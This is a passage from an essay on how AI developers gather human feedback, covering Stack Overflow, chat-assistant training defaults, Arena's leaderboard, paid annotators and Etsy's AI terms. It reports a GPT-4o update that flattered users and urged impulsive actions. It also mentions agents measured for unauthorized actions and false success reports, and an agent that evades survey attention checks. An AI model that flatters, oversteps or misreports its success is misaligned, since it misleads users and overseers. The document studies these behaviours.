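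The increase was uneven. On the third of sites where answers had been edited least before ChatGPT, the words rose by about 29% relative to the comparison lists, while on the most edited third they did not rise. How often people revised their own answers predicted this difference, and edits by others added little predictive value. The difference also appeared in answers that nobody had edited, so editors had not simply removed the telltale words. Liu suggests that people who keep revising their answers may have had less use for a chatbot. Alternatively, quick generated answers may have been more useful and more welcome on the least edited sites, many of which were small product-support forums.

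Model-written posts affect the votes as well as the text. When a member upvotes an answer that a model wrote, the vote records a human judgment of a model's writing, so a developer who uses such votes to learn which human writing people prefer will be partly wrong. Model-written posts also weaken an assumption in Han and colleagues' study, which relies on the ban to treat posts after ChatGPT's release as human-written. If some members had a chatbot polish their questions, the questions could look more advanced than they were.

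Liu's data end in March 2024, two months before the OpenAI announcement, so the increase cannot be a protest against the deal. After the announcement, one angry member did threaten that kind of protest, saying they would post only answers generated by OpenAI's models so that the models would end up training on their own output.

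## Chat assistants: user conversations as training data

Programmers now ask chat assistants many of the questions they once posted on Stack Overflow, and the companies that run the assistants can train on those conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its assistant, Claude, to allow this, with the setting already switched on. Before 2025, it had not trained on users' chats by default. GitHub made a similar change to its coding assistant, Copilot, in April 2026. OpenAI and Google were already training on personal users' chats unless they opted out. None of the four companies gives an opt-out rate in its policies or announcements. Usage figures are a poor substitute because people can keep using an assistant but tell it less and rate its answers less carefully.

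### How a conversation becomes a training signal

The most direct signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which a developer can use as a reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it then offered in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It did not estimate how much the ratings contributed. User feedback had also misled the company before the launch. People in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

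Ratings can also make a model more accurate. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) notes that OpenAI trained reward models on reports of false answers submitted through ChatGPT's feedback buttons, along with other labelled comparisons. These reward models made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

OpenAI has also asked ChatGPT users who request a second answer whether it is better or worse than the first. Their replies are preference data in the form needed to train a reward model. A lone thumbs-down is harder to interpret because the developer has no second answer for comparison. The answer may have been bad, the question hard or the user strict.

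Many users give feedback in their follow-up messages, without pressing a rating button. Someone who asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis has pointed out a fault in the first answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of GPT models. In 30 of the 34 conversations they labelled by hand, the user's second message contained feedback. Their broad definition of feedback includes rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. Most of the feedback was negative.

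To turn a complaint into training data, the researchers had a stronger model rewrite the faulty answer to fix what the user had complained about. Training a model on the rewritten answers improved its results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The researchers also used a reward model to compare the rewritten answers with ones the stronger model had written from scratch. Even when the reward model was given the user's complaint, it preferred the rewritten answers only 48% of the time, so the complaints added little to what the stronger model could do without them.

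The feedback is also hard to find. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to pick out feedback messages in whole conversations, it found only 36% of them. Praise was a particularly unreliable sign of quality, because some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests.

A conversation can be useful even if the user gives no feedback, because it contains a realistic question whose answer a reviewer can judge. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats with its assistant, Gemini, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses their suggestions to improve its models.

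### Anthropic's change of August 2025

In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic called privacy a core principle and said that it had never trained its generative models on data from users. In December of that year, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on customers' data by default but could do so with permission, and that pressing a thumbs button counted as permission.

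The new terms in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, through those plans. New users would choose during signup whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to accept the terms and decide. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude, though they could change the setting later.

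The pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and a much smaller toggle for AI training, which was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the toggle agreed to training. The Decoder, a technology news site, called this a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. It also reported that people who did nothing by the deadline would be allowing training. According to Anthropic, however, people who never answered would lose access to Claude, and their chats would not be used for training. The change therefore falls between opt-in and opt-out, because users had to answer to keep using Claude, but the easiest answer allowed training. Anthropic also emailed users about the change, as Wheeler notes, so it was not the kind of quiet revision that regulators have warned about.

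In 2024 Anthropic promised to train on users' data only with their explicit permission. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether clicking "Accept" with the training toggle already on counts as explicit permission.

Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. eMarketer, a market research firm, reported that some Reddit users were reconsidering Claude because of the five-year period. Anthropic also keeps feedback, such as ratings, for five years, down from ten.

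The changed terms applied to old chats only if the user resumed them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use the entire conversation, so adding one message to a chat from 2024 appears to make the older messages available for training too. A user could do this without meaning to. Deleting a chat excludes it only from future training.

Anthropic said it made the change mainly because chats would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help its safety systems detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations. Both reasons plausibly explain why the company wanted more data, but not why the toggle was on by default. eMarketer objected that the default put the burden on users, who might feel misled if they accepted without realising how long Anthropic would keep their chats.

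The best defence of having the toggle on by default is that few people change settings, so having it off would probably have given Anthropic far fewer chats, and from an unusual group of users. But for the same reason, leaving the toggle on is weak evidence that a user agrees.

### How the other assistants compare

People who left Claude over the new terms would have found similar defaults elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on for personal plans until the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting now called Keep Activity is on, and HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* describes saving chats as the default. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on the interactions of Copilot users who had not opted out.

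| Assistant | Training on personal plans | Older data | Retention | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Toggle on in advance, but users must confirm | Used only if the user resumes the chat | 5 years with training, 30 days without | Excluded by default |
| ChatGPT | On by default | Opting out covers new chats only | Saved chats stay until deleted; temporary chats up to 30 days | Excluded by default |
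| Gemini | On by default | Opting out covers future chats only | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if reviewed; 72 hours if Keep Activity is off | Separate terms; administrator controls the settings |
| Copilot | On by default | Policy applies from 24 April 2026 | No period in the announcement | Business and Enterprise excluded |

Opting out of training in ChatGPT or Gemini covers new chats but does not remove those already collected. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that new conversations will not be used for training. Google lets people delete saved chats, but it keeps chats for up to three years if reviewers have already read them.

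In Gemini, opting out by turning off Keep Activity also keeps new chats out of the user's saved activity and stops some connected apps from working. ChatGPT had a similar drawback in 2023, according to the interview study *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023). All but one of the participants found the more visible opt-out, but it also turned off their chat history. Users could keep their history by opting out through a form, but they could reach it only through a link in a help article. OpenAI has since separated the training and chat history settings.

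Copilot can learn from what programmers do as well as from what they write. GitHub's list of the data it may use includes suggestions that a user accepted or modified, the surrounding code, file names and thumbs ratings. When programmers edit a suggestion, they correct Copilot's output, but they do it to improve their program, not to train a model. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub says that it does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, though it may train on code that Copilot processes while someone is working in one. People who had already opted out of the collection of this data for product improvement stayed opted out. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that the change does not affect students and teachers with free Pro plans.

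GitHub justified the change partly by citing "established industry practices". It also reported that training on data from Microsoft employees had led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. The appeal to industry practice becomes stronger each time another company adopts the same default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, although a notice in its chatbot did. Google's current notice does describe a way to opt out.

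The business exemptions also affect which feedback developers receive. An engineer's or lawyer's conversations are usually excluded from training if their employer pays for the assistant, but not if they use a personal account. If companies with valuable expertise are more likely to buy business accounts, their employees' corrections will be scarce in the training data even if nobody opts out.

### What a rating sends after an opt-out

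Opting out of training does not cover ratings in the three general assistants. If a ChatGPT user has opted out and then presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A version of the policy on OpenAI's main website, dated March 2026, omits this rule. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a rating, detaches it from the user's ID and may train on it. Anthropic says the same applies to its commercial products, although it does not otherwise train on data from them by default.

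Google collects the most. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google may take their last 24 hours of chats as context, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Reviewers can read all this, and Google may keep it for up to three years. GitHub seems to be an exception, because it counts ratings as interaction data and promises not to train on any interaction data from people who opt out.

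Developers have good reason to want the conversation, since a thumbs-down is of little use without the answer it refers to. But the rule makes rating riskiest for people who have discussed something private. They may unknowingly share a conversation they had meant to keep out of training. Users who know the rule may stop rating such chats, leaving developers with less feedback on medical or legal answers, for example.

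There are other exceptions. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models that enforce its rules. OpenAI may train on sessions in a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, regardless of the user's setting. Ordinary training excludes Claude's incognito chats and the temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, so people can ask a private question without changing the setting for their other chats.

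### What users know, and who gives feedback

If most people leave training on, they may be unaware of it. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chat assistants at least once a week. Of these, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve models, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not do so. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, so the opt-out rate in this group was probably no higher than that. Awareness may have risen since then, especially among Claude users, who all had to respond to a question about training.

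Among survey respondents who used assistants at work, 28.8% reported entering nothing sensitive, and 22.3% reported always removing or changing sensitive details. People were less careful in their leisure time, when 25.8% never edited sensitive details, compared with 18.8% at work. These figures are self-reported, and some people may not consider a question about their depression sensitive. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether people disclose less after a company changes its terms.

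People who give ratings also differ from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments. In the survey, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written comments. Both figures are probably far above the average for all users, because the researchers recruited partly on AI forums and screened some participants by asking whether they had submitted feedback.

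People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, get better results for their own tasks or report faults. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive the survey listed. Only 11% of the commenters had received any reply or update from OpenAI. If people keep commenting because they want to help, a change of terms that offends them could reduce feedback more than it reduces usage.

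### Why people keep using assistants they distrust

*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of people's attitudes to chatbots in group chats on services such as Discord and WhatsApp. Many participants underestimated how much the bots could see, but even those who understood it well typically kept using them because they were useful. Usefulness probably also keeps people using Claude or ChatGPT, although those conversations are private rather than in groups. Chat users get immediate answers and produce training data as a by-product, whereas people who answer questions on Stack Overflow work for others' benefit and can stop without losing much. Switching to another assistant also achieves little when the main alternatives have similar defaults.

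For a chat assistant, it makes sense to apply the earlier model of benefit against expected loss to each question separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user values any answer at 8 points, and that the loss from unwelcome reuse is 2 points for an ordinary question and 20 for one about the user's health. If the user puts the chance of reuse at 0.1, the expected losses are 0.2 and 2, and the user asks both kinds of question. If a change of terms raises that estimate to 0.5, the expected losses rise to 1 and 10. The expected loss on a health question now exceeds the 8-point benefit, so the user drops those questions or makes them vaguer, but still asks ordinary ones. If one question in ten is about health, usage falls by at most 10%, and not at all if the user asks the vaguer versions, but the developer loses all of this user's candid health questions.

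Users give up rating answers more easily than asking questions, because they get almost nothing for rating. Suppose the same person has opted out, so that only rated chats can be used for training, and gets 0.5 points of satisfaction from helping. If the chance of unwelcome reuse is 0.1, rating an ordinary chat is worthwhile because the expected loss is only 0.2 points. If the chance rises to 0.5, the expected loss is 1 point and rating is no longer worthwhile. The person then stops rating answers but asks as many ordinary questions as before.

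Less candour can also distort the remaining ratings. A user who asks about a medicine without mentioning a kidney condition may get an answer that is correct for most people but useless to them. If the user presses thumbs-down, the developer records a fault in the model when the problem was the missing detail. Opt-outs can also skew the ratings if the users who opt out differ from the rest.

Anthropic introduced its pop-up gradually, so it could have measured some of these effects. A company that chose at random who saw such a notice first could compare those users with people who had not yet seen it. It could look at how often each group gave ratings and, with suitable privacy protection, how often they raised personal subjects. Both groups would be using the same model in the same weeks, so neither a new release nor the season could explain a difference between them.

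## Volunteer voters and paid annotators who rate AI answers

Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, invites visitors to judge AI answers, which people who use ChatGPT or Claude seldom set out to do. AI developers also pay annotators to judge answers. Arena began in 2023 as a university project funded by gifts. It now sells evaluations, based on its visitors' unpaid votes, to the developers whose models it ranks. The number of votes has grown enormously since 2023, but nobody seems to have studied whether the early voters stayed or whether people vote less carefully. The evidence on paid workers is better. In experiments, people whose pay was cut after they agreed to a job often quit or did less work, but the effect on quality was less clear.

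### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then the names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they choose, or chat with one, and Arena collects data from those sessions too.

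Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that also underlies reward models. A reward model scores individual answers, whereas Arena gives each AI model a single score for all its answers. The scores follow the scale used for chess ratings, on which the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one, so two models can be ranked even if voters have never compared them directly. This works only if the recorded votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

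Arena, formerly LMArena, discards some votes before it calculates the scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, published under the old name, reports that removing over-repeated prompts eliminates about 10% of votes. Arena also drops votes from conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary, but the changelog doesn't give the percentage.

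### From university project to company

LMSYS, a research group, and a lab at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in May 2023 and called it Chatbot Arena. In a policy last updated in May 2024, LMSYS (2024) told visitors that the project was "only funded by gifts, in money, cloud credits, or API credits", and that the gifts came with no conditions.

The project became a company in April 2025. Its founders admitted they hadn't fully worked out the business model, but LMArena expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would help them improve their models. In May it raised $100 million and promised to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space". On 16 September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which offers customers detailed analysis of the community's feedback, samples of the data to check the results, and guaranteed delivery times, according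 to LMArena's *New Product*.

Arena's revenue grew quickly. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, thanked the community when annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million. In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

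| Date | Votes | Monthly users or visitors | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 800,000 in total | – | None; funded by gifts |
| May 2025 | Over 3 million in total | – | None |
| September 2025 | Over 2 million a month | Over 3 million | Paid service launched |
| January 2026 | 50 million since May 2025 | – | Over $30 million |
| June 2026 | Over 82 million in total | Over 10 million | $100 million |

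Arena now gives a vaguer visitor figure, claiming that tens of millions of people visit each month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October funding.

In return for their votes, voters get free access to models they would otherwise have to pay for. Scale AI, a company best known for its paid annotators, copied this arrangement for a rival ranking in September 2025. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that taking part was "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors saw the free access as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

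### What voters were told about their votes

Arena has always shared votes with AI developers, and it said so. Over two years, it changed how much it promised to give the public in return.

Under the 2024 policy, LMSYS would periodically publish 20% of its votes along with the prompts and answers. A developer could ask for early access to comparisons involving its own models. For an unreleased model, it could see the model's rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes. In both cases, LMSYS would share only data that it would later publish.

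That guarantee is missing from the May 2025 policy. Instead, LMArena promised that from 1 July it would publish all the votes behind the public ranking, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. It said it might also publish some prompts and answers if users had consented. By April 2026 the policy no longer mentioned the 20% limit or promised to publish all the votes. Arena now says it releases "a fraction" of its data and gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve them.

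It is unclear how far LMArena kept its 2025 promise. In January 2026, the company reported 50 million new votes and the open release of 145,000 comparisons, about 0.3% as many. The smaller number may include only comparisons published with their text, in which case the company could have released votes without the text separately.

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last updated in February 2026, gives the company broad rights over users' content. Users grant a perpetual, irrevocable licence that allows Arena to "derive revenue or other remuneration" from that content, which is defined to include prompts and other input, and so presumably votes. Arena can change the agreement at its sole discretion.

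Arena's voters already knew in 2024 that developers would use their votes, so charging developers may have changed voters' expectations very little. Someone who voted mainly to support open research has more reason to object, like the Stack Overflow members who were angry about restrictions on the data dump. But most current voters joined after Arena had gone from a gift-funded site to a company, and they get the same free access as everyone else.

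### Private tests and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The first serious criticism of who benefits from the votes came just as Arena was becoming a company. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer that had entered models in the ranking and suspected that Arena was showing them too rarely.

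Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately on Arena and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10. Each version also brought its developer more prompts from Arena's visitors. When the researchers entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

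Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because some get more favorable votes by chance. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer who enters many copies and keeps the highest-scoring one exploits that same noise.

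The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. The experiment's margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Arena calculates a smaller boost of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and notes that it shrinks as new votes arrive. Luck alone therefore gives a modest, temporary advantage, but it could decide first place when scores are close.

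Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differ in quality and found much larger gains. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is good.

Whether tuning a model to please Arena's voters is a good thing depends on how well their tastes match what people need from a model. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4, tuned to appeal to human voters, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the data's share of the training examples from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5%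 to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. As Arena points out, an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained model. It does suggest that developers can improve a model on the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write without improving it much elsewhere.

The other complaint was that volunteers were mostly helping large companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, and that developers of closed models together received 61.4%. Arena disputed an earlier claim that open models had received only 8.8%, because that figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Arena's figure for open models is 40.9%, close to the 38.6% implied by the revised paper.

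In response, Arena now lists the models it has retired, states that developers may test several versions, and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. It did not adopt the two recommendations that would have burdened developers most, which were to publish every private score and to limit the number of versions. The 2026 policy guarantees only that at least 20% of comparisons will be between publicly available models. Up to 80% can therefore include an unreleased model, so volunteers who want to help the public choose a model may spend much of their time testing products for developers.

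### Did voters respond to the company?

Total votes rose from about 3 million in May 2025 to more than 82 million in June 2026, so commercialization did not stop people voting. But a protest by the original voters would barely show in these totals. The company reported that its community grew more than 25-fold in 2025, so the departure of every original member would have reduced its size at the end of the year by less than 4%.

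The published figures also do not show steady growth. The 50 million votes cast between May 2025 and early January 2026 average more than 6 million a month, but in September the company gave a rate of just over 2 million a month. The total rose by roughly another 29 million from January to June 2026, or about 5 million a month. Taken literally, these figures mean voting slowed by about a quarter after the paid service had become established, even as the audience grew.

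There are more ordinary explanations. A popular Google image generator, nicknamed nano-banana, brought a rush of visitors to the site in August 2025, which would have raised the vote count for the earlier period. The figures are also rounded, and Arena may not have counted votes consistently. Without a similar site that remained non-commercial to compare it with, there is no way to tell how much people would have voted otherwise.

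Arena has also changed how it gets votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These votes have counted towards the ranking since May and have considerably increased the number of votes per day. Because they come from people who wanted to chat rather than to judge, a rise in votes is no longer good evidence that more people want to vote.

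The new votes are also better in some ways and worse in others. The prompts are longer and harder and more often involve coding, which makes the judgments more informative. But the voters favoured the answer on the left, which suggests that some of them were not comparing very carefully. They also favoured models from the developer whose model they had just used. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores, which corrects the average but does not make careless votes more reliable.

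Commercial success also creates a risk of manipulation, which is separate from whether honest voters resent the company. When a ranking affects how investors and customers see a model, somebody may try to manipulate it. Arena's terms forbid bad-faith votes and payment for votes, and the 2025 policy lists limits on votes per internet address and checks for automated voting. It is not known how much manipulation gets past these measures.

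Arena could fairly easily test how carefully people vote by showing visitors the same pairs of old answers every few months. A fall in agreement about which answer was better would indicate less careful voting, regardless of changes in the newest models. Arena could run the test separately on people who chose to compare models and on those whose chats it had converted.

The site is also becoming less dependent on deliberate votes. Its newer ranking of AI agents uses signals such as whether people download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or correct the agent. The Alignment Index, added in October 2026, measures how often agents take unauthorized actions or falsely report success. People supply these signals by working, much as Copilot users do when they edit a suggestion. They would keep doing so even if they lost interest in voting, as long as they still found the site useful.

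### Paid annotators whose terms changed

Paid annotators depend on the work for income, so a change in their terms affects them more directly than volunteers. It may alter their pay, the time allowed for each task, or whether the work continues.

In September 2025, The Guardian reported on people who rated answers from Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said the time allowed for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, even though a task could involve reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words. The rater doubted that the work was still good enough. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It also said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

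Wired reported the same month that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people working on Google's AI products, some of whom believed they were being punished for complaining about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic paid its direct employees $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions.

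Mercor recruits people to train and test AI models. According to press reports, in November 2025 it ended a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people and invited them to join a very similar one at $16 an hour instead of $21.

None of these reports compared ratings from before and after the change. At GlobalLogic, quality could have fallen even if raters felt no resentment, because a rater with half the time can check fewer facts. At Mercor, the people with the best alternatives were the most likely to turn down $16 an hour. If they were also the better annotators, their refusals would lower average quality.

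### Experiments on pay and fairness

Economists have tested how workers respond to such changes, though mostly in jobs that are easier to check than rating AI answers. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired people to catalogue library books for six hours at an expected €15 an hour. When the workers arrived, some learned they would get €10 and others €20. The pay cut reduced output by more than 20%, and the effect lasted. The raise did not increase output, though a further test with bonuses showed that people could work considerably faster.

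An experiment closer to annotation took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?* (2016), Chen and Horton offered workers less for further tasks after they had completed some at a higher rate. Many quit, but fewer did when the employer gave a reasonable explanation, so workers evidently cared about fairness as well as money. Some evidence suggested that an unreasonable explanation led those who stayed to do worse work.

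Chen and Horton also found that when an employer lowered pay without explicitly asking workers whether they wanted to continue, the workers did not quit and their work did not noticeably deteriorate. Default settings in chat assistants work similarly, since few users refuse a change that doesn't require them to make a decision. A company can therefore avoid losing workers by drawing less attention to a pay cut, so a low quitting rate is poor evidence that workers think the new terms are fair.

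Higher pay alone seems to improve quality less than one might expect. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied the pay for two kinds of task on Mechanical Turk. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. In *When 3 + 1 > 4* (2016), Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra hired 266 people online for data entry. Those hired at $4 an hour did no more work than those hired at $3, but people who accepted $3 and then unexpectedly got a raise to $4 did more than either group.

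These experiments are relevant to changed terms because what people were led to expect matters in all of them. They are weaker evidence about human feedback. An employer can count catalogued books or check a transcription against the original, but a careless choice between two AI answers is much harder to spot, so quality could fall more than it did in the experiments. However, developers often compare annotators' choices with each other or with their own, as OpenAI did in its summarization project, and annotators who want to keep a well-paid job have reason to be careful.

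### Annotators who use language models

An annotator can also save effort by asking a chatbot to do the task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes, which show whether someone pasted in the text, and trained a program to recognize ChatGPT's summaries. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample was small and ChatGPT was already good at summarizing, so the estimate should not be applied to crowd work in general. It also dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release.

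A larger follow-up by the same group and others, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half. However, summaries by workers asked not to use a model contained less of the essential information, so a developer who bans models may get less complete text, even if more of it is written by people.

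More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), about 34% of participants on Prolific, another site for paid research, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. This is close to the earlier estimates, but it counts people who had ever done so rather than the share of answers affected, and some users may not have admitted it. Detection has also become harder. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive respondents.

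None of these studies shows that distrust drives people to use chatbots. The workers in the 2023 experiments were doing an ordinary task under terms that had not changed, and they had a financial reason to save time. If a summary pays $1, a worker who takes 10 minutes to write it earns $6 an hour, while one who finishes in 2 minutes with a chatbot earns $30. A worker who trusts the employer has the same incentive as one who feels cheated. Blocking copy and paste reduced chatbot use, which also suggests that convenience was the motive, because blocking makes the shortcut slower without making anyone less resentful.

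Distrust could still increase workers' chatbot use. A researcher could measure its effect by telling a random half of the workers, after they had started, that their answers would also be sold for AI training. Pay and tasks would stay the same, so any difference in chatbot use between the two halves would come from that disclosure. Paying a different random group by the hour instead of by the task would show how much of the remaining use comes from workers trying to save time.

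Such tests would be more difficult for ratings than for summaries. Researchers can examine the text and keystrokes of a person who pastes in a summary, but they have only a click from a person who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better. Arena's volunteers have little reason to ask a chatbot, since they earn nothing by voting faster and can skip a vote. Paid annotators do have a reason, and when they act on it, the developer gets a language model's preference instead of the human one it paid for.

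## Etsy and Meta: AI terms revised or paused after protests in 2026

Crowd workers who dislike new terms can do little but quit or put in less effort. Sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, and publishers that use Meta's Facebook and Instagram won concessions in autumn 2026. Etsy promised not to train AI models to copy its sellers' work, although it kept a broad permission to train on their listings. Meta paused terms that would have let it collect content from business users' own websites. Both companies acted before the new terms took effect, whereas DeviantArt and Lofter reversed course only after launching their tools. Etsy had its reputation with buyers to protect, and Meta faced a court order and a competition complaint. Neither company seems to have acted for fear of running short of training data.

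### Etsy's permission to train on listings

Etsy published its new terms on 26 October 2026, to take effect on 16 December. They allowed Etsy and its "third party partners and vendors" to use members' content to "develop, train, test and improve" AI. Morton reports in *Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content* (2026) that this content includes listing photos, descriptions, videos, reviews and forum posts. The clause made no exception for older uploads.

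Sellers had already given Etsy a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt their content and to let other companies do the same. Morton points out that Etsy may therefore have been training AI on listings before October. James Ossman, Etsy's vice president of customer operations, told sellers on 16 November that the company's practices had not changed.

An Etsy spokesperson said the company wanted to improve language models that help sellers run their shops, show buyers relevant items and detect fraud. Etsy's privacy policy also mentions summaries of reviews. Reviews are the part of this material closest to human feedback because they record buyers' judgments. When a seller leaves, Etsy also loses future reviews from that seller's buyers. Cognitive Surplus, a stationery and gift business that closed its shop, had collected nearly 12,000 reviews in 13 years, or about 900 a year. The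 net loss is probably smaller, since some of those buyers will review purchases from other Etsy shops instead.

The October clause was "subject to any applicable opt-out rights", but Morton found no general way for US sellers to keep their photos and descriptions out of training while continuing to sell. Sellers in the EU and UK may be able to object to the use of their personal information, but that may not include pictures of their products. Etsy also barred outsiders from training AI on the site's data without its permission, even if they collect the data by hand. This protects sellers from some unwanted reuse, but Etsy still decides who gets access.

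### The November revision

By 20 November, Etsy had told The New York Times that it would revise the terms, and it published a new version three days later. Chief executive Kruti Patel Goyal admitted that the company should have explained the October changes better. The new terms state that Etsy "won't use Your Content to train AI models designed to replace your ...". They also rule out training models designed to make "copycat versions" of sellers' items.

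| | Terms before the change | 26 October version | 23 November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Not mentioned | Allowed for Etsy, partners and vendors | Allowed for Etsy, partners and vendors |
| Stated purpose | Mainly running and promoting the marketplace | "Including" improving services and safety | Helping Etsy provide, operate and improve its services |
| Copycat models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Etsy promises not to train them |
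| Opt-out from AI training | Not mentioned | Refers to any rights in the privacy policy | Reference removed |
| Core licence | Perpetual and irrevocable | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Much depends on how "designed" is interpreted. If Etsy trained an image model to help sellers improve their product photos, and the model could also imitate a particular illustrator's cards, Etsy could argue that it had not designed the model to imitate them.

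The wording about other companies is weaker still. Etsy says its "purpose" in working with partners and vendors is to support sellers and not to enable imitation. Morton notes in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* (2026) that this describes Etsy's intentions without clearly binding its partners to the same restriction. Okeke, in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules* (2026), reads the promise as covering partners too, but the text covers only what "we" will not do.

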